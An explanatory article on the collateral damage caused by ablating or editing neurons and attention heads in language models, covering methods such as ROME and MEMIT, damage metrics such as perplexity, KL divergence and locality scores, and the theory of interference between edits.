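# Collateral damage to general capabilities from ablating or editing neurons and attention heads

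## Components, ablation and editing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Training sets its weights, billions of numbers in current models, but leaves no record of which weights produce which behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, have traced particular behaviours and facts to small sets of parts inside the model. Some then switch those parts off, or rewrite their weights so that the model gives a different answer. Collateral damage is whatever the model loses beyond the intended target. The loss may be as slight as a wrong answer about a related fact, but Yang, Sun and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that rewriting a single fact sometimes stops a model from producing coherent text.

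### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Each layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, computes something from the result, and "writes" its output by adding it back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

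So a component can't send its output only to the component that uses it. Every later layer reads the same sum, and neurons have to share its dimensions because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call a feed-forward layer. The attention block consists of several attention heads running in parallel, each of which moves information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. The heads' outputs add up, so it is easy to remove one head and leave the others in place. The MLP block handles each position separately. An input matrix expands the vector into a larger hidden layer, whose units are called neurons. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and an output matrix projects the result back to the size of the stream.

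Most recent models add a third matrix to the MLP, a gate that scales each hidden unit. A neuron in a gated MLP still adds its activation times one row of the output matrix to the residual stream, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Weight Patching* (2026). Heads, neurons and single weights all count as components, meaning parts that a researcher can change individually.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each neuron in an MLP layer as a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches some texts better than others, and its output weights are a value, the vector added to the residual stream when the key matches. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to examine the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring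 pattern for every key, such as fragments about television shows or fragments that break off partway through a time range.

The values were much harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed the text fragment that most activated the matching key in only about 3.5% of cases. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but too low for the layer to work as a lookup table. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in roughly 68% of cases or more, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. These results make it less likely that deleting one neuron would delete one fact.

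The per-neuron formula is still in use; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead treat the whole output matrix W as one memory, a view that matters more for editing. The key k is the full vector of neuron activations at a token position, and the value is v = Wk. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) One matrix then holds many associations, so changing the value for one key means changing weights that other keys also use.

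### Finding the components behind a behaviour

Localisation is the search for the components that a behaviour or fact depends on. The method that needs the least computation uses gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one number inside the model changed slightly, and one backward pass yields gradients for all neurons. However, the effect of a slight change may be a poor guide to the effect of silencing a fully active neuron.

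In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) scored each neuron's contribution to a fact. They raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, averaged the gradient of the right answer's probability over those steps, and multiplied the average by the activation. To discard neurons that respond to phrasing or syntax, they repeated this for several wordings of the fact and kept only the neurons that scored high on most of them. In BERT, a small model from 2018, this left about four neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation (two capitals, say) shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. As a check, the researchers set the chosen neurons to zero, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. Doubling the activations raised it by 31%.

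Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed to study how models recall facts, compares three runs of one prompt. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they repeat the corruption but restore one recorded activation, at a single layer and token position, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

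They traced 1,000 facts in this way in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP output at that position recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. This is the evidence for the claim that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts.

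The most direct test is trial ablation, which means switching the component off and seeing what the model can no longer do. The test needs a control, because switching off any component may lower performance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random attention heads as the control. Zeroing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

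All of these tests measure activations, but someone editing a model needs to know about its weights. Sun and colleagues point out that a component can look critical only because it collects or amplifies a signal that other components produced. They instead copy one component's weights from an instruction-trained model into its base model and check whether an internal signature of instruction-following reappears. The components that passed this test were mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal. A signal therefore need not be strongest where training put the ability.

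### Kinds of ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on another text.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that nothing makes zero a neutral value for the model, although it looks like the natural meaning of "off". Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text. During training, the later layers always received a contribution of about 5 from it, and their weights adapted to that. Setting the neuron to 5 removes only the variation. Setting it to 0 also removes the constant contribution, so the later layers receive a sum that never occurred in training and that their weights were not tuned to handle.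 *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues that, for this reason, zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can still disrupt relevant components in later layers.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablating a component harms a model. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component passed to the rest of the model, and *spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value itself. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that harms the model's performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, so on this task nearly nine-tenths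 of a typical zeroed component's apparent importance came from using zero as the replacement value. The loss under the best constant was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling.

That ratio probably does not carry over to newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on tests of grammar. The patterns of losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations are almost exactly zero in the models with close agreement, but often not in GPT-2. Results for the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern, with mean ablation lowering the GSM8K score by 36.3% and zero ablation by 40.6%. There is therefore more reason to doubt a zero-ablation result on GPT-2 than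 the same result on Llama.

Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference texts and leave what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. This is useful for isolating a narrow task from general grammar processing, but it can hide collateral damage, because a component's contribution to general grammar may survive the ablation.

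Researchers usually ablate components while the model runs, without changing its weights. Pruning permanently removes components, usually many at once. Dai and colleagues did this on a small scale in BERT, setting the output weights of 20 neurons to zero to try to erase a whole relation, such as people's places of birth.

### Rewriting a fact

An edit changes the weights so that the model gives a different answer to some question. Yang and colleagues sort editing methods into fine-tuning (more training on the new fact, under constraints), meta-learning (a second network predicts the weight change) and locate-then-edit, which includes KN, ROME and MEMIT. These three differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

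Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons (KN) method edits the few neurons that gradient attribution has linked to a fact, excluding those that many facts of the same relation share. It subtracts the vector for the old answer from each remaining neuron's output weights and adds eight times the vector for the new one. In BERT, the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of trials.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, changes the output matrix of one middle MLP layer. It first computes a key for the subject by averaging the activations at the last token of the subject's name over 50 random contexts. Next it searches for a value vector that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty if the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" shifts. Then it alters the matrix so that the key returns the new value, while the values for other keys change as little as possible.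 ROME uses the same layer for every fact, whereas KN looks for new neurons each time. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers would work equally well.

Researchers disagree about whether what such an edit changes counts as knowledge. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME did much worse when the test reversed the statement or replaced words with synonyms, and concluded that the edit rewrites an association between particular tokens.

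MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME to many facts and several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it changes the output matrices of layers 3 to 8, and each layer supplies a roughly equal part of the required change. It edits the lowest layer first and recomputes the activations after each edit, because changing one layer alters the input to the layers above. The researchers used it to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once.

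The number of facts and the order in which they are edited matter as much as the method. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a single editing operation from sequential editing, which applies several operations to the same model in turn. In both cases, an operation can edit one fact or a batch. A thousand facts can therefore be edited in one batch, in a thousand successive edits, or in ten successive batches of a hundred. KN and ROME edit one fact per operation, while MEMIT edits batches. In a sequence, every edit after the first starts from weights that earlier edits have altered.

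Yang and colleagues edited GPT-J with facts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 deliberately false statements, but restored the original weights before each edit. Even a test on thousands of facts may therefore involve no model with more than one edit.

### The change, its consequences and the damage

Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer about a footballer's team from Real Madrid to Liverpool. The model should then name Liverpool even when the question is reworded.

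The edit should also change some related answers, since he now plays in the Premier League instead of La Liga and has a different manager and home stadium. Cohen and colleagues named these changes the ripple effects of an edit, and Yang and colleagues list the ability to reason from the new fact as a separate property, portability. An edited model that names Liverpool but still puts him in La Liga has failed to update his league, so its old answer is now wrong.

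Damage is the reverse case, in which an answer changes when it should have stayed the same. After the edit, the model should still give the same birthplace for the player, place his former teammates at Real Madrid, and be able to add two numbers. Locality, the share of answers outside the edit's scope that stay the same, is meant to detect this damage. It works only if the test defines that scope correctly. A test that expects every other answer about the player to stay fixed will count the correct new league as damage. Some cases have no clear answer. A transfer from Madrid to Liverpool makes it likely that the player has moved house, but that isn't part of the edit.

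Ablation can also make it hard to tell collateral damage from the loss of the function a component normally performs. Zeroing the five GSM8K heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on plain arithmetic by 60.2%, more than it lowered the score on the word problems used to select the heads. This could be collateral damage to arithmetic, or the heads may have done arithmetic all along and been first identified using word problems.

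## How the damage is measured

The most direct way to measure the damage from an ablation or edit is to give the model the same tests before and after. Researchers mostly use public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In PIQA, the model chooses between two answers to a question about everyday physics. In HellaSwag, it chooses among four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's missing last word. Guessing scores about 50%, 25% and 0% respectively, so a model that scores 53% on PIQA after an ablation or edit has lost nearly all of the ability the test measures.

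A benchmark can only reveal losses in the skills it covers. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into the open model OLMo-2, then repeated the edits with a different sample of the text MEMIT uses to work out which existing associations to protect. The two edited models scored 77.6% and 77.4% on HellaSwag but 35.2% and 48.5% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, so testing on HellaSwag alone would have missed the difference between them.

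Accuracy can also stay nearly level while many individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with copies compressed by removing some weights or rounding them to fewer bits. Across six ways of rounding, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gains and losses roughly cancel because the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices tends to be smaller when its answer is wrong. In Llama-2-70b, this gap averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A small disturbance is therefore more likely to change a wrong answer, and some of those changes produce the right one. Removing the last layers of Llama-2-13b, which is a large ablation, had a similar effect. Flips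 rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, even while accuracy held steady.

Compressed models that matched the originals' accuracy but had many flips (answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right) did worse than the originals in open-ended dialogue, as judged by GPT-4. But a flip from wrong to right is hardly damage, and a model that was nearly undecided on a question had little knowledge to lose. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), which compresses models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks, counts newly failed and newly passed answers separately.

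### Perplexity

Benchmarks are too slow to run after every edit. Yang and colleagues' single-edit experiments in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* took around 43 days on one data-centre GPU, even though they only measured perplexity on 50 sentences after each edit.

Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss per token, where the loss on a token is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A mean loss of 2.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) gives a perplexity of 7.39, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. If an edit raises the mean loss to 2.1, perplexity rises to 8.17. An extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting value.

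Mean loss doesn't show how the extra loss is spread across tokens. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in the test text depend on one narrow skill, and an ablation raises their loss from 1 to 6 nats. The probability the model gives the right token falls from 37% to 0.25%, so the skill may well be gone. Yet mean loss rises by only 0.05 nats and perplexity by about 5%, the same as if every prediction in the text had become worse by 0.05 nats. If nothing in the test text depends on the skill, perplexity won't change at all.

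Yang and colleagues tested whether perplexity could replace benchmarks. They computed perplexity on 1,000 English sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and other web pages. They then edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7b to produce versions of each at 23 perplexity levels, using whatever editing method and number of edits each level required. Twenty levels lay between the unedited model's perplexity and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They ran three benchmarks on each version of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and six on each version of Llama-2-7b.

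Higher perplexity generally went with lower scores. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the versions, was statistically significant (p < 0.01) for every pairing of model and task. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, because scores there reached their minimum early.

This correlation is good evidence that perplexity can reveal a collapsed model, which is all that Yang and colleagues claim for it. They treat a perplexity above 1,000 as the sign of collapse. Because the versions they compared ranged in perplexity from about 37 to 50,000, the correlation is much weaker evidence about small changes, such as a rise from 37 to 40. A model can also lose far more ability on some tasks than on others at the same perplexity. When a run of MEMIT edits raised the perplexity of one of their Llama-2-7b models from 37 to 100,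 its PIQA score fell from 78% to 71%, while its Natural Questions score fell from 18.6% to 1.2%.

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) also found that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy in compressed models varied by benchmark, from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. Damage that makes every option less probable by the same factor raises perplexity without changing the score, while damage that swaps the order of two nearly tied options can lower the score with hardly any change in perplexity.

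### Divergence from the original model

Perplexity can also stay level while a model's predictions change a lot. Dutta and colleagues point out that lower probabilities for some tokens can cancel higher ones for others. When they plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia text, the changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. Such noise, however large, leaves the mean loss unchanged.

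Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the cancelling. At each position it compares the original model's probabilities P for every possible next token w with the changed model's probabilities Q:

KL = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)]

KL divergence is zero when the original and edited models' output distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a difference at one position can't offset a difference at another. It can be computed without knowing the correct answers. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and the share of flipped answers.

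Studies usually report KL divergence as an average over tokens, and averages from different models or texts are hard to compare. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. When a model's output scores shift slightly, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the shift, but KL grows with its square. The number of changed top tokens therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL.

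Suppose two edited models are each tested on 100 tokens. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.0025; in the second, one token has a KL of 0.25 and the rest have zero. Both average 0.0025, but by the square-root rule the first should change about ten times as many top tokens. Across Felicio's models and texts, the number of changed tokens for a given square root of average KL varied fourfold. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, tracked the changes much more closely, with a median of 1.05 changed tokens per unit of total variation. But on code, that ratio fell below one for two of three newly tested models.

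When a model is edited, KL counts the intended change along with any other changes. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, separated the two after writing 3,000 facts into Llama-3-8B. At the positions where the new answers belong, KL was 4.94 for their own method, KLOD, and 4.96 for a rival method, UltraEdit. They then left out the new answer's token, rescaled the remaining probabilities and measured again. KL dropped to 0.15 for KLOD but only to 4.65 for UltraEdit, so KLOD had changed little except the answer, while UltraEdit had also greatly changed the probabilities of other tokens.

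### Locality and neighbourhood scores

Some studies compute locality by checking whether the edited model gives the same answer as before, and others by checking whether it gives the answer in the dataset. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact with a different test, the neighbourhood score. Suppose an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The test uses prompts about other native speakers of French, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The score is the share of these prompts for which "French" is still more probable than "English". A companion score, the neighbourhood magnitude, is the average difference between the two probabilities.

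Both scores leave out the probabilities of all other tokens. If the edited model gave "Spanish" a probability of 90%, "French" 2% and "English" 1%, the prompt would count as a success.

Locality can also miss the collapse of a whole model. Yang and colleagues describe a single edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Locality was a perfect 1, but perplexity had reached 6,275 and the PIQA score had dropped to 54.6%, close to chance. Another edit, which moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, had a locality of 0, although perplexity was still 68, the same as before the edit, and the PIQA score was within 0.1 points of the original. Yang and colleagues attribute these mismatches to the small number of unrelated questions sampled and to the simplicity of the task, which asks for only a short completion.

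The measure plainly failed on the Motion edit. It may not have failed on the Vanderbilt edit, since an edit can spoil an unrelated answer and leave general ability intact. Jeong and colleagues saw this on a large scale: after 3,000 CounterFact edits with UltraEdit, Llama-3-8B had a locality of 6.4%, but its average over five benchmarks fell only from 62.1 to 60.8. Locality can also stay high when general ability falls. Kwon and colleagues note that locality prompts usually come from the same kind of data as the edits, so they can't detect a loss of mathematics or coding ability.

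The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the formula. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. After a mention of the Louvre, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Ordinary neighbourhood prompts never name the edited subject, so they are unlikely to set this off. The researchers therefore built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J after single edits:

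| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on the longer prompts, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read. Editing therefore doesn't account for all of ROME's fall from 0.79 to 0.33. It is better to compare each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. For ROME, the gap is 0.04 on CounterFact and 0.30 on CounterFact+. For MEMIT, it grows from 0.01 to 0.23. Constrained fine-tuning, which had looked no better than ROME, does much better than both by this measure.

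Prompts that begin with the edited statement are still needed when damage is measured by KL divergence. On plain neighbourhood prompts, ROME and constrained fine-tuning had nearly the same KL divergence from unedited GPT-J. When the edited statement came first, ROME's divergence was more than three times that of constrained fine-tuning.

Neighbourhood scores also barely respond to large changes in how strongly a method protects other facts. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, which has an adjustable penalty on changes to other associations. When they reduced the penalty by a factor of 10,000, the neighbourhood score fell from 89.7% to 87.1%, while KL divergence on the same test rose from 0.015 to 0.552. The edited model's most probable next token matched the unedited model's on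 74.1% of prompts, down from 95.4%.

They recommend reporting this overlap for the top token or for the top five or ten. It is more sensitive but probably overstates the damage, because a model that now begins its answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts" hasn't lost any knowledge. It also covers only the first token of the answer. Their main evidence for the measure is that it changes in step with the penalty, but this is partly true by construction, because the penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original state and overlap measures that same drift.

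### Supplying the correct answer

Many editing studies use teacher forcing instead of letting the model write its own answer. They feed in the correct answer token by token and check at each step whether the model would have predicted the next token. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with "Albert" can still get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right after being given "Wilhelm". Liu and colleagues found that, with teacher forcing, unedited Llama-3-8B got 37.6% of answer tokens right on questions where its own answer disagreed with the dataset.

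Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual scoring inflates reported success. Under that scoring, six editing methods tested on three models succeeded on about 96% of edits. The researchers then added ordinary task instructions to the prompt, let the model write freely until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. Average success fell to 38.9% on their own set of everyday questions, and to 43.8% and 55.7% on the established editing datasets ZsRE and CounterFact. Because success also fell sharply on the established datasets, harder questions can't account for most of the drop.

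Teacher forcing was only part of the cause. In controlled tests on Llama-3-8B with task instructions, letting the model build on its own tokens lowered ROME's success from 93.0% to 85.1% and MEMIT's from 90.7% to 78.6%. Cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer hid more errors. When a language model judged the answers, ROME scored 78.3% with the cutoff and 55.6% when the edited model stopped on its own. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

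The same shortcuts can make collateral damage look smaller. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B with WISE, locality was 74.3% under the usual scoring and 10.4% when the model generated text freely. For Llama-2-7b edited with FT-M, a fine-tuning method, the figures were 42.0% and 7.2%. Teacher forcing is still common in 2026. Jeong and colleagues use it for their main measures of edit success but also report results from free generation.

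### Controls

The natural control for an ablation is a random set of components of the same kind, equal in number and size and preferably from the same layers. For an edit, it is a random change of equal size to the same weights. One random draw isn't enough because the effect can vary widely between draws, as it did with the random attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The unedited model also needs to be tested on exactly the same prompts, or the drop on CounterFact+ would look worse than it is.

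Whether a comparison with a random control reveals a difference depends on the measure used. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) compared pruning a model's smallest weights with pruning random ones. Perplexity distinguished the two no better than chance, but a measure based on where the pruned model's output first departs from the original's could tell them apart. If a study finds no difference in perplexity between chosen and random components, the choice may therefore still have mattered.

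Felicio found that nine kinds of disturbance, including pruning, layer removal and random noise, changed nearly the same number of top tokens when KL divergence was equal. Counting changed tokens therefore measures the size of a disturbance but doesn't show which abilities it damaged. Identifying those requires testing on several tasks, including some far from the edited facts.

Averaging over edits can hide rare collapses. Suppose that 4 edits in 1,000 collapse the model, cutting its PIQA score from 75% to 52%, and the rest do no harm. The average score falls by less than 0.1 points, and a researcher who benchmarks a random sample of 100 edits has about a two-in-three chance of missing every bad one. Yang and colleagues suspect that such sampling and averaging are why earlier studies overlooked single edits that collapse a model. Average perplexity can exaggerate the damage instead, because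 one collapsed model with a perplexity in the hundreds of thousands can outweigh a thousand healthy ones. A study should therefore report the worst result and the number of collapsed models as well as the mean.

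## What theory predicts about interference

ROME and MEMIT calculate their weight changes from explicit formulas, so researchers can predict part of the collateral damage before running a benchmark. For a single matrix, the formulas show how far the output for an unrelated key moves when an edit changes the output for the target key.

### The ROME update

Collect the keys that a middle MLP layer produces on ordinary text as the columns of a matrix K, and the values it should return as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left the layer's output matrix W at the least-squares solution, the matrix with the smallest total squared error ‖WK − V‖². At that minimum the derivative of the error is zero, which gives

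WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

An edit needs a new matrix W′ that returns the new value v∗ for the subject's key k∗. Many matrices do this, and ROME picks the one that keeps the old error smallest:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k∗ = v∗

The usual way to minimise something under a condition is to add the condition to the objective, weighted by an unknown Λ (a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector with one entry per output dimension), and set the derivative to zero again. The result is

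W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

and the condition W′k∗ = v∗ fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The numerator, v∗ − Wk∗, is the edit vector, which is the new value minus the one the matrix returned before. C is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean and up to a constant factor that cancels. It is large in directions where ordinary text often produces strong activations. The true K and V are unknown, but the solution depends on them only through C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text.

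Training doesn't minimise ‖WK − V‖², although *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still lists this minimisation as an assumption of MEMIT. The assumption makes little difference when predicting damage, because V can be defined as the outputs W currently gives for the keys in K, which W then fits perfectly. ROME's problem becomes changing those outputs as little as possible, and the formula stays the same.

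### Leakage onto other facts

To see what the edit does to some other key k, multiply the weight change by k:

W′k − Wk = r(k) × (v∗ − Wk∗), where r(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The edit moves the output for k along the edit vector by a fraction r(k) of the full edit. This fraction is 1 at k = k∗, and the edit has no effect on the output for k when r(k) is 0.

In a layer with only two neurons, let k∗ = (0.8, 0.6) and k = (1, 0). If C is the identity matrix, so that both directions are equally common, the numerator is 0.8 and the denominator is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the edit leaks onto k at 80% of its full size. If the first direction is more common and C = diag(4, 1), the inverse divides the first coordinate by 4. The numerator becomes 0.2, the denominator becomes 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the leakage falls to about 38%.

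The reduction has a cost, which shows up on a key that points in the rarer direction:

| Leakage onto | C = identity | C = diag(4, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 80% | 38% |
| (0, 1) | 60% | 115% |

With C = diag(4, 1), the output for (0, 1) moves further than the output for the fact being edited. This can happen because the formula minimises the total squared shift across keys, not the shift for each one. If ordinary text produces the key (1, 0) four times for every (0, 1), the squared shifts over those five keys sum to 1.92 with the second update and 2.92 with the first. Using C therefore protects common directions but can change the output for a rare fact more. Abilities that Wikipedia text seldom uses, such as writing code, should get little protection. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that the choice of text sample affected GSM8K far more than HellaSwag.

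The formula depends on meaning only through the keys, so editing one fact about a subject can disturb others. A language model processes text from left to right, so its key at the last token of "Danielle Darrieux" is the same whether the sentence goes on to her mother tongue or her birthplace. In both cases r(k) is close to 1 and the matrix adds nearly the whole edit vector. C cannot prevent this, and ROME's only safeguard is the penalty on changes to "[subject] is a" during the search for v∗. This also explains the poor scores on CounterFact+, whose prompts name the edited subject before asking about someone else.

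Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this ratio and measured it in eleven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-13b and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the keys of 128 subjects from CounterFact and computed the ratio for every pair. At every layer, the ratios averaged about zero and clustered tightly around it, but a few were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, the ratio between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00. By the formula, an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

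The names in each such pair probably end in the same token. This is a simpler explanation than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is that the names are related because both men were native Russian speakers. It would also explain the ratio of 1.00 they found between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", products of rival companies. GPT-J runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so its first MLP layer processes each token without information from the others and must produce identical keys for identical tokens. ROME edits middle layers, where earlier layers have combined information from the whole name, so such perfect overlaps should be rarer there.

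They also conclude that larger models have less leakage. Most of their evidence is the kurtosis of the ratios, which rose with model size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, but it is a poor measure of leakage because doubling every ratio would leave it unchanged. Their plots of the ratios are better evidence. In the first layer, the ratios bunch closer to zero as models get larger, from GPT-2 small up to GPT-J.

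### Many facts at once, or one after another

ROME's hard condition covers one fact. For a batch, Meng and colleagues replaced it in MEMIT with a second sum of squared errors. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts and V₁ their new values, with K₀ and V₀ for the old ones. MEMIT minimises

‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

and the same steps as before lead to the weight change

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

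Here R = V₁ − WK₁ contains one edit vector per fact. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The weight λ, typically 15,000, sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones. At each edited layer, MEMIT scales R down to that layer's share of the change.

Because the new facts are now terms in a sum, MEMIT doesn't write them exactly. With a single new fact, the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗. In the two-neuron example with C₀ = diag(4, 1), q is 0.52, so MEMIT writes 34% of the edit and 13% leaks onto (1, 0), which is still 38% of what it wrote. A larger λ shrinks the edit and the leakage by the same factor, so for one fact it weakens the edit without making it more selective. With a batch, the formula can trade the new facts off against one another, which a sequence of single edits can't do.

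Leakage accumulates over successive edits. Hu and colleagues show that n ROME edits to one matrix shift the output for an unrelated key by the sum of n terms, each a ratio times an edit vector. Later edits also shift the outputs for facts written earlier in the run, because C is estimated from ordinary text and stays fixed, so it does not include their keys. In a run of 100 edits, the first fact undergoes 99 later shifts and the last undergoes none.

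The sum grows faster when the shifts point in similar directions. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated output of length 1 by 0.01. If the shifts point in independent directions, the squares of their lengths add, and 100 edits move the output by about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. If they all point the same way, the lengths themselves add, and the output moves by 1. After 10,000 edits, the output has moved by about 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

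Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly, which is what happens when the edits' contributions point in the same direction. Their measurements suggest slower growth for most facts, because the ratios average zero, so positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Contributions align only when the ratios have the same sign and the edit vectors are similar. This could happen if an editor gave many people with similar keys the same new native language.

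*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates alignment with an extreme case in which N edits all make Biden the answer to who is president of the United States. Each edit adds the same weight change, so the total is N times as large. ROME wouldn't behave this way, because after the first edit the matrix already returns roughly the new value, so the next edit vector would be close to zero.

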